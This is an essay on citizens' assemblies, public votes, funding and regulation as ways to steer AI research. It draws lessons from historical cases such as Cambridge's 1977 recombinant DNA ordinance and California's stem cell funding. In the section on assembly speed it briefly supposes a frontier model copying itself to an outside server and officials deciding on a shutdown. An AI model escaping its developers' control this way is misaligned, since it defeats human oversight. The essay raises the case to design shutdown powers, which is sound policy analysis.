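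Two of the teams found that people who had deliberated were more likely to think the public could help guide how AI behaves. This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that the public can do so. One of the two teams also produced guidelines that had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, even on vaccine information. Because the team designed its process to find guidelines with support from all sides, the result shows that common ground exists but not that Americans agree about most things.

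None of these exercises appears to have measured participants' views on superintelligence before and after deliberation, so it is still unknown whether deliberation would make people more or less willing to accept it. The Swiss result might suggest that opposition would soften, but members there heard about existing AI with obvious uses. People might react quite differently to several days of evidence about the chances of losing control.

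### Who picks the question and the experts

Whoever pays for an assembly usually chooses its subject. Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, says it chose AI for its panel because the technology was a hot topic. That reason is harmless, but sponsors can have other motives. Kris Rose, who works at IBM, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that governments and companies should involve the public, partly because this would ease people's anxiety and encourage them to use AI. A sponsor who hopes for that result has little reason to ask the public a question if the answer might be no.

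Sponsors can let members choose the issues, as EPFL did, but the experts still influence which issues members think of. EPFL supplied the main speaker, and one of the 20 proposals asked the government for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients. Members may have been right that Swiss research needs money, but they would probably have heard better arguments against the funding from a speaker whose employer had nothing to gain from it.

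Members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. This suggests EPFL wasn't openly biased, since 39 adults would probably have noticed. It's weaker evidence that nothing important was missing, because people can't easily notice that an argument they have never heard is missing. An assembly on superintelligence could reduce this problem by letting critics and supporters of the labs each choose some of the speakers and letting members call their own witnesses.

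### Advice that nobody has to take

Most assemblies can only advise. An organiser of the Belgian panel said its purpose was not to replace legislators, according to Democracy Technologies. The same article describes a small but growing backlash from people who think assemblies take power from elected representatives. Advisory assemblies are easy to ignore, but letting them make law would give a small group of unelected people authority over everyone else.

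There are several options in between. A parliament could promise to debate and vote on each recommendation, or put the most important ones to a referendum. Micah Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, suggests publishing a record of which recommendations officials adopted and which they dropped. Officials could still reject recommendations, but the public could more easily blame them for doing so.

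*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Kevin Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years, after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from drafts by labs, researchers and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. Companies could decline to adopt any of them, but the federal government would buy models only from companies that had adopted one.

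This would give ordinary people real influence, because few companies would want to lose those contracts. But people would again influence only how models behave. A lab could sell the government a model that followed one of the council's constitutions and spend the income on developing superintelligence. Congress could extend the idea by refusing contracts to any company that develops certain kinds of AI without public approval. Companies would oppose this much more strongly, and some might give up the contracts instead.

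### Whether assemblies are too slow

EPFL published its report three months after the Swiss assembly finished. If the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it nearly doubled in that time. Frazier's constitutions would stay in force for two years, and at the same pace the tasks would become about a hundred times longer over that period. He would let a government body that tests AI recall the council early if capabilities changed too much.

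A proposal from 2026 replies to this objection by giving assemblies only the work that suits them. It divides the governance of AI into four tasks:

| Task | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Decide what society values and how much risk it will accept | An assembly |
| Find out what caused a technical incident | Specialists |
| Respond to an emergency | Officials, within limits that an assembly helped to set beforehand |
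| Judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately | An assembly |

If a frontier lab's model copied itself to an outside server, there would be no time to recruit a citizens' assembly by sending out 7,000 letters. Engineers would find out what had happened, and officials would decide within hours whether to shut the model down. But an assembly could have met a year earlier and recommended that officials be free to order a shutdown of up to two weeks without a court's permission. A later assembly could hear evidence on whether officials had kept to that limit or abused the power.

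This reply is convincing when the assembly is mainly deciding questions of values. Members don't need to know the latest test results to decide whether anyone should be allowed to build a system that nobody can switch off. This division of labour resembles Kitcher's well-ordered science, in which experts supply the facts and representatives decide what they want.

It works less well when the values and the facts are hard to separate. Suppose an assembly recommends stopping any project with more than a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. Someone still has to estimate that chance for each project. If one respected specialist says 0.1% and another says 20%, whoever chooses between them effectively decides whether the project goes ahead. An assembly could make its rule more practical by saying who must produce the estimate, and that the project should wait if independent specialists disagree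 too much.

Some organisers hope to save time with AI. Language models can summarise thousands of comments in minutes, but Weinberg warns that they tend to drop unusual opinions and make people sound more united than they are. If 200 of 10,000 people worry about what a transport plan will do to one neighbourhood, a summary may reduce their concern to a general remark about the community. Having AI simulate the citizens is even quicker, but two essays in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* criticise this for replacing real participation.

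### A global assembly

A national assembly excludes people in other countries, although superintelligence would affect them too. Organisers launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in September 2024 with the support of Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, planned for it to start with climate change and take up AI in early 2026. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that lists this assembly among its supporters, was still working in September 2026 to make citizens' deliberation part of international talks on AI. One option considered in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) was a cheaper version, in which partners would hold local discussions under a common framework and combine the results in a global report.

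Landemore proposes three stages because she isn't sure how much time is left. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never be allowed to do. People from around the world would then discuss the results online. Finally, national assemblies and referendums would lead to a global assembly, which could change or reject everything that came before. The earlier stages would provide at least a draft if powerful AI arrived sooner than expected.

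The first stage would leave out people who avoid AI, which is a serious flaw. Unlike Americans in general, those who use AI several times a day trust AI executives more than their member of Congress, so a survey of chatbot users could greatly overstate public support for the labs' plans. Landemore admits that the sample might be unrepresentative, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and that later generations corrected the exclusion. That correction took a very long time, however, and a decision to build superintelligence might be impossible to correct. It would be safer to have an independent body interview a smaller random sample that includes non-users.

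*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, comes closest to giving the public a say over the direction of research. It proposes a global assembly, independent of labs and governments, to help set how fast the most capable AI advances. Landemore and Tang compare the race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the others lose the stag. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. On this view, the United States and China are like the two countries in Grace's game, and each would hold back if it trusted the other to.

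Landemore and Tang argue that Washington and Beijing each need a way to check on the other and a witness that both find credible. Outside evaluators with access to the labs could do some of the checking, but the labs hire them and define the limits, which won't reassure a foreign government. An assembly of ordinary people from many countries might seem fairer, since neither government would have chosen its members or its limits. But it couldn't find a secret data centre, so it would still depend on inspectors whom both governments allowed in.

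Language differences would also cause practical difficulties. In an earlier global assembly on climate change, speakers had to keep pausing for translators, who didn't always have time to convey everything, and members who spoke English had easier access to information. AI translation could help, but it works less well for languages with little written training material, so their speakers might still be at a disadvantage.

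Landemore doesn't expect a global AI constitution to be enforceable in court. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners still invoke even though many countries violate it. She also suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint research or supplies of chips. These penalties would put real pressure on most countries, but they would work only if the United States agreed to them, because it controls much of the supply of advanced chips. The United States could hardly be made to impose them on itself.

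## Laws, votes and public funding that have changed the course of research

Landemore's global assembly would rely on governments to carry out its decisions. Voters, city councils and public funders have had more direct power over scientists, and have used it in different ways.

| Case | Who decided | Decision | Did research move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | City council, advised by a board of residents | Allow most recombinant DNA research under strict rules | Some did, at first |
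| Switzerland, 1998 | Voters | Reject broad restrictions on genetic engineering | Scientists feared it would, but the restrictions failed |
| California, 2004 | Voters | Borrow $3 billion for stem cell research | Yes, to California |
| United Kingdom, 2008 | A research council, advised by experts and the public | Fund two of six uses of nanotechnology in medicine | No sign of it |
| Netherlands, 2015 | Researchers and a coalition of institutions, using the public's questions | Adopt 140 broad research questions | No sign of it |

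### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research involves joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a public funder of medical research, turned many of them into rules for the scientists it funded. The rules ranked laboratories by security, from P1 to P4. That same month, people in Cambridge read in a local paper that Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in their densely populated city.

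Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, and in July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. *Current Opinion*, written at the time by Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, reports that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments, but *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes it as a halt to all recombinant DNA work.

The council also asked for a review board. Some people wanted it to combine supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but the city manager wrote to the council that he had rejected this idea because it would create antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976). The board's members included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and neighbourhood leaders. They heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Meanwhile, the council extended the moratorium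 by three months. The board then agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

In February 1977, the Cambridge city council voted 9–0 to pass the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology*, which banned the most hazardous experiments and set up a city committee to review every proposal. Each institution's own safety committee had to include someone from the community. Harvard could easily have afforded the fine of $200 a day for breaking the rules, but the city's health commissioner could also close a laboratory that broke them.

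Some scientists worked elsewhere while the rules were new. Thomas Maniatis left Harvard for a more secure laboratory in New York, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Walter Gilbert did important gene cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. Harvard's P3 laboratory was still under construction, so the ordinance wasn't the only reason to leave.

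Companies came to Cambridge despite the rules. When the biotechnology firm Biogen wanted an American laboratory in 1980, an investor warned it that Cambridge would limit its work. Biogen chose the city because it wanted to be near MIT and Harvard and because neighbouring cities were unpredictable. Somerville had refused a permit to another firm, the Genetics Institute, and considered banning the research. Biogen's enquiry also revealed that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978. The company helped negotiate a new version, which the council passed in 1981.

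Greater Boston now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology research. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), Scheffler says he thinks the rules helped, because a banker lending money for a factory wants to know whether it will still have its permits and sewers in ten years. Feldman and Lowe also argue in *Consensus from Controversy* (2008) that the strict ordinance anchored the industry. But the universities would have attracted companies anyway, and the industry also grew quickly in California, where some firms looked for lenient towns. The evidence that the rules didn't drive the industry away is stronger than the evidence that they attracted it.

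### The Swiss vote on genetic engineering

In June 1998 the Swiss voted on an initiative to ban genetically modified animals, the release of any genetically modified organism, and patents on modified plants and animals. BioWorld reported that it would also have required researchers to show that their work was useful and that they had no alternative. The rules would have applied to private companies as well as universities.

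*Gen-Schutz-Initianten verlieren einen Abstimmungskampf der Superlative* (Menzi, 2010) describes the campaign over Switzerland's gene protection initiative, then the most expensive referendum campaign in Swiss history. The government and the pharmaceutical industry opposed the initiative, and some scientists campaigned against it so actively that several professors faced an official complaint. Opponents consistently called it the "gene ban initiative". Voters rejected it by two to one, on a turnout of 41%.

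In a survey after the vote, only 56% of voters supported genetic engineering in principle, so at least a tenth of voters must have rejected the ban without supporting the technology in principle. Menzi attributes this to the many sceptics who put their hope of cures for incurable diseases ahead of their doubts. Something similar could happen in a referendum on superintelligence, since many Americans see good reasons both for and against it.

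Researchers had feared that a yes vote would force biomedical work overseas, according to Times Higher Education. The initiative lost, so they were free to carry on and their fear was never tested. But the initiative still changed the law. While considering it before the referendum campaign, parliament backed a motion for new rules on permits, liability and labelling. Clivaz (2002) reports that the government's first draft of the resulting law was partly meant to counter the initiative.

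In 2005, Swiss voters accepted a much narrower restriction, a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. Parliament has extended it several times, most recently in June 2025, and it now runs until the end of 2030, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the government's biosafety committee (SECB). People who think technological progress is inevitable would expect a rich country to adopt these crops, but Switzerland has delayed growing them commercially for two decades.

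The moratorium exempts field trials, but it may still affect research. In Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO ban*, the head of the federal agricultural research body says plant breeders don't know which methods they can legally use for new products. A company has less reason to pay for research if it may never be able to sell the result.

### California's stem cell money

In 2001 President George W. Bush barred federal funding for research on any new line of human embryonic stem cells, because creating one destroys an embryo. The research remained legal with other funding. In November 2004, 59% of California voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research. The Los Angeles Times' *Funding of Stem Cell Agency Is Hampered* reported that the measure would provide about $300 million a year, compared with about $25 million from the federal government.

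Lawsuits held up the bonds until 2007. Opponents argued that the measure illegally gave state money to a committee that elected officials didn't directly manage. Universities still started hiring straight away. The Los Angeles Times' *Stem Cell Programs Forge Ahead* (2006) describes how they recruited scientists from Harvard, MIT and Australia before the state had paid for any research. But the delay led two cancer researchers whom Stanford was trying to recruit to choose Singapore instead, because they weren't sure the money would come.

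California's share of American papers on embryonic and similar stem cells reached 45% in 2009, while its share in two comparison fields stayed between 15% and 18%. These figures come from *Investing in research advances stem cell science*, a summary of an academic study published by the state agency CIRM. California was already an early leader, so state funding can't account for the whole difference. Between 2010 and 2013, about 55% of the state's papers on embryonic stem cells acknowledged it.

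The federal restriction had a much smaller effect nationwide. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) compared papers on embryonic stem cells with papers on other stem cells, which the restriction didn't cover.

| Where the authors worked, 1999–2010 | Share of embryonic stem cell papers | Share of other stem cell papers |
|---|---|---|
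| United States (limits on federal funding) | 34% | 29% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% |
| Countries that constrained the research | 11% | 28% |

The United States did at least as well in the restricted field as in the unrestricted one. Work became concentrated in states that paid for it, and American scientists collaborated more with colleagues in countries with flexible rules. Scientists in the constrained countries, many of which banned the research, published far less of it than expected from their other stem cell work. Refusing to fund research is therefore a weak way to stop it if others are willing to pay. A legal ban seems to work better within a country's borders, although countries that pass bans may have been less interested in the research to begin with.

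Scientists in China, India and Brazil told one interviewer that American reluctance gave them an opportunity. The research that Bush objected to most, creating new embryonic stem cell lines, fell slightly in the United States, but countries with flexible rules did more of it.

Proposition 71 has had a lasting effect. In 2020, voters gave more money to the agency it created, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), and reserved part of it for research on the nervous system. CIRM approved a research budget of $662 million for 2026–27, its largest ever (CIRM, 2026).

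### Choosing and not choosing in Britain and the Netherlands

In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, had £15 million for research on nanotechnology in medicine. It had already asked academics, doctors and industry which topics looked promising, and they had identified six. It then held workshops in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea, with 22 members of the public in each city. Each group met twice, read material that experts had checked, and discussed it with scientists.

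Scientists were excited about implants that would monitor a patient and adjust treatment automatically. Richard Jones, a physicist who advised the council, said that members of the public thought this gave too much control to a gadget (Corbyn, 2008, *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*). The public preferred early diagnosis, which would help people make their own decisions, and drugs that reach the right part of the body. According to Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, the expert committee that made the final recommendation picked the same two topics.

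Jones denied that the public's views alone had decided the matter. The headline of Corbyn's article was also exaggerated, since the council replied in Times Higher Education that it still accepted proposals in every area of nanotechnology. Scientists who wanted to develop the implants could apply for other funding, so they did not need to move abroad.

In 2015, the Dutch government invited everyone to send in questions for scientists. It received nearly 12,000, including whether the universe is a computer and whether a basic income is viable. Researchers combined them into 140 larger questions. A coalition of universities, funders, research institutes and employers' federations then grouped these into themes and led the follow-up. In *A National Research Agenda and the Self-understanding of Modern Universities*, Claassen and Düwell argue that democracy played no role after the first stage,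 apart from a minister's approval, and that parliament made no relevant contribution.

By the end of 2021, the Dutch Research Agenda had supported 190 projects with €200 million, according to the consultancy Technopolis Group. Research Professional News' *The Dutch Research Agenda incorporates thousands of questions submitted by the public* later put its budget at €130 million a year. But Technopolis Group found that the projects didn't address most of the submitted questions, and that the coalition had grouped topics without choosing between them. Scientists may also have submitted questions about their own fields in the hope of getting funding.

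The British exercise gave fewer than a hundred people a real choice, while the Dutch one reached thousands but produced an agenda so broad that almost any research could fit it.

### How AI research compares

Laws, votes and funding steered research best when officials could tell who was doing it. A P3 laboratory is a specially built room, and scientists have to get stem cell lines from somewhere. Training a frontier AI model also leaves large traces, because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but it is harder for outsiders to see what the chips are doing. The same data centre could train a model to find new drugs or to do AI research, and a single model may do both.

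The public also controlled something researchers needed. NIH's rules applied only to work it funded, so they didn't bind a private company like Biogen. Cambridge's ordinance did, because the city could regulate any lab within its borders. Public funders similarly have little power over frontier AI labs, but these labs need land, electricity, chips and customers, and governments can attach conditions to all of these.

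Adding public money, as California did for stem cell research, is much harder in AI. Proposition 71 offered about 12 times what the federal government was spending on embryonic stem cells. A public programme 12 times the size of the $30 billion OpenAI was reportedly seeking would cost $360 billion. Voters could still use smaller sums to fund work that companies neglect, such as independent safety tests or tools designed with nurses and teachers, without closing off existing lines of research.

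Cambridge also had seven months to deliberate between its moratorium and its ordinance, and the first genetically engineered medicines were still years away. At the recent pace, the length of the tasks that AI models can finish would nearly quadruple in that time. A moratorium on AI would give the public time only if it stopped development while a board deliberated, as Cambridge's did for the experiments it covered.

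The Cambridge board addressed more specific questions than most of the debate about AI does. It decided which experiments could take place, in what sort of laboratory, and who would check, and it left aside the philosophical questions about genetic engineering. An equivalent board for AI might decide, for example, whether a company may let models design their successors without human approval. A board would find it much harder to say anything useful about whether AI is good for humanity.

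### Licences and prohibitions

Requiring companies to get a licence before training a model would change research most directly. The government would set a threshold, usually an amount of computing power, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before training a model above that threshold. A prohibition would ban all training above the threshold. Either would give a lab a strong reason to work on safety first, or on narrower models that the rule doesn't cover.

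The main American laws are less strict. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, and tell the state about catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally, but they don't need permission to build anything. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a thirty-thousandth of the money OpenAI was seeking. Cambridge's fine was small too, but the city could also close the laboratory.

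In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to drop that rule and bring the law closer to California's.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them, and would fine developers that refuse at least $1 million a day. This bill and the FRONTIER Act will each lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass it first.

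A rule about release affects research only indirectly. A lab that expects to fail the test has less reason to build the model, but a lab that wants an automated AI researcher for its own use may not need to release it. Cambridge's committee, by contrast, reviewed proposals before experiments began. Doing the same for AI would mean reviewing plans for large training runs, and companies would object that nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do. A regulator could reply that this uncertainty is a reason to approve training in stages, with tests at each stage.

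### Liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. This gives it a reason to drop research whose risks outweigh the profits, without an official having to identify that research. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for harm. Like the testing bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

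Liability works well for moderate harms but badly for enormous ones, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a project would earn a company $15 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would cancel the project. But a company worth only $1 trillion would expect to pay just $10 billion, so going ahead still looks profitable.

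Compulsory insurance would help, because insurers would charge more for dangerous projects and might refuse to cover some. No insurer could cover human extinction, though, and nobody would be left to sue after extinction. Liability could therefore discourage labs from releasing products carelessly, but it can't replace a decision about whether to permit superintelligence.

### Public money and computing power

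Governments can influence companies they don't fund through what they choose to buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. The order, like Frazier's proposed council, is about how models behave. But it is a precedent for attaching conditions to government contracts, and Congress could set different ones, such as independent tests before a company starts a larger training run.

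The stem cell case suggests that conditions on public contracts would have limited effect by themselves. When Bush restricted federal funding, the work moved to other funders, and frontier AI labs have many customers besides the government. Conditions are more likely to work on companies that depend heavily on public contracts.

Governments can also influence research by providing public computing power. California's AI law also set up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research in the public interest. If the state builds it, officials could reserve time on it for work that companies have little reason to do, much as EPSRC reserved money for early diagnosis. This would do more to broaden research than to restrain the labs.

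The federal government can also use funding to discourage state regulation. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws told federal officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws they consider onerous. A state that wanted to restrict AI research would have to weigh the possible loss of that money.

### Permits for data centres

Local governments can use the power that Cambridge used over data centres, because these need land, water and electricity. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a huge data centre. Residents had worried mainly about its use of water and electricity. The developer went ahead with plans to build outside the city, using a cooling system that needed much less water.

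The vote changed the building's design but did not affect AI research. Refusing permits can slow research in general by making computing power scarcer, but it slows work on a hospital's diagnostic tool as much as a lab's work on superintelligence. It may even lead companies to reserve their chips for their most profitable uses.

A permit could be more selective if it covered how a company uses the building. A city could ask the operator to report very large training runs to an inspector, as Cambridge asked for reports on experiments. Few city councils have the expertise to read such reports, so a state agency would probably have to. Companies might also challenge the city's authority. Massachusetts's highest court ruled in the 1980s that federal law didn't prevent towns from setting stricter health rules for research on toxic chemicals, but Congress could pass an AI law that overrides local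 rules.

### Taxes and union contracts

Korinek and Acemoglu both worry that companies have too much incentive to replace people. American payroll tax adds to that incentive. An employer who pays a worker $60,000 also owes 7.65% in tax, or $4,590, for a total of $64,590. If an AI system can do the job for $62,000, replacing the worker saves the company $2,590, even though the worker would be $2,000 cheaper without the tax.

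Lowering the tax on labour, or raising it on AI, would keep her in her job. It would also eventually affect research, because labs develop what customers pay for, and more customers would want tools that help employees. Congress has moved in the other direction. The tax law that Trump signed in July 2025 lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers, and of research carried out in the United States. Companies can take both deductions whether or not the equipment or research replaces workers.

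A tax can change whether an employer chooses a person or AI only while the two cost about the same. If the system in the example cost $6,000 a year, no plausible change in payroll tax would save the job.

Unions can bargain more directly for technology that assists workers instead of replacing them. In February 2025, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract that bans fully automated equipment but lets employers introduce technology that keeps people at work. Companies that sell port machinery to American customers now have a reason to design it for human operators. Similar contracts for office workers could create demand for AI that assists them.

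Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and self-employed people, such as translators, generally can't bargain together because competition law treats them as separate businesses. A union contract also binds only the employers who sign it. If a non-union rival automates and cuts its prices, workers covered by the contract may still lose their jobs.

### International agreement

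An agreement between countries could restrict research everywhere at once, and would remove each country's fear that a rival was taking advantage of its restraint. For AI, governments would probably have to agree on a limit on training runs, count the most advanced chips, and let inspectors into data centres.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can make binding rules. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI legally binds countries that ratify it, but it generally leaves out research on systems that aren't yet in use. The European Union's AI Act also exempts most research and testing before a product goes on the market. The treaty and the Act are designed to govern products, so they would need new provisions before they could stop a company from developing an AI system.

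### Whether the work would just move

The stem cell figures support the common warning that restricted research moves elsewhere. Two researchers chose Singapore only because they were unsure about California's funding. A frontier AI lab could similarly move some of its work abroad, and foreign labs could hire its staff.

How much it matters that research can move elsewhere depends on the purpose of the restriction. A Cambridge resident who feared bacteria in her sewer was safe from them if the experiments moved to New York. Someone who wants to prevent superintelligence perhaps gains some time, but little else, if a company builds it in another country. Local rules therefore work well for noise, water use and unsafe laboratories, but poorly for dangers that cross borders.

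Moving a frontier lab would still be harder than moving two scientists. Biogen accepted rules it could have avoided because it wanted to be near MIT and Harvard, and AI companies have similar reasons to stay near their staff and investors. They also need enormous numbers of chips, and the United States could apply its rules to any company that buys American chips or sells to American customers, wherever it trains its models. Reaching a Chinese lab that used Chinese chips and sold its models only in China would require an agreement with China.

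### Companies writing their own rules

Large companies can turn regulation to their advantage. If a licence costs $20 million in testing and legal fees, OpenAI can easily afford it, but a start-up may have to give up. Regulators also depend on companies for information, and may come to share their views. Biogen helped shape the ordinance that applied to it, and Zuckerberg drafted the White House Accord.

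Biogen's case is less worrying than it sounds. The company got its main request, an annual inspection instead of a full public review every year. In return, it accepted health monitoring and fees, and promised to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewers. The negotiations included public hearings where neighbours could object, and the council made the final decision, with Vellucci voting against.

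Thresholds can protect smaller companies. California's law, for example, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Thresholds don't prevent regulatory capture, since large companies will still lobby over the details, but without any rules those companies would make the decisions alone. A legislature could also have a board of residents with no money at stake review the regulator. The Cambridge board reported that the possible loss of research funds or scientists had never been an issue in its deliberations.

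### Rules that go out of date

A law on AI may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every eight months, then after two years a company could match a model at California's threshold with an eighth of the computing power, and the law wouldn't cover the new model.

Cambridge had to revise its ordinance within four years. The council had written it for university experiments, which generally used less than ten litres of bacteria, but companies then wanted to grow hundreds or thousands of litres. In 1981 the council added a separate process for large-scale work. That was quick enough for biotechnology, but an AI regulator would need to be able to change its threshold within months, or base it on what a model can do.

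Cambridge's original ordinance required scientists to follow NIH's guidelines as NIH amended them, so the city didn't have to vote on every change. But if NIH decided that a type of experiment was safer than it had thought, the city's own committee had to approve the looser rules before they applied in Cambridge. A law on AI could similarly let technical experts tighten the limits at once but leave elected representatives to decide whether to loosen them.
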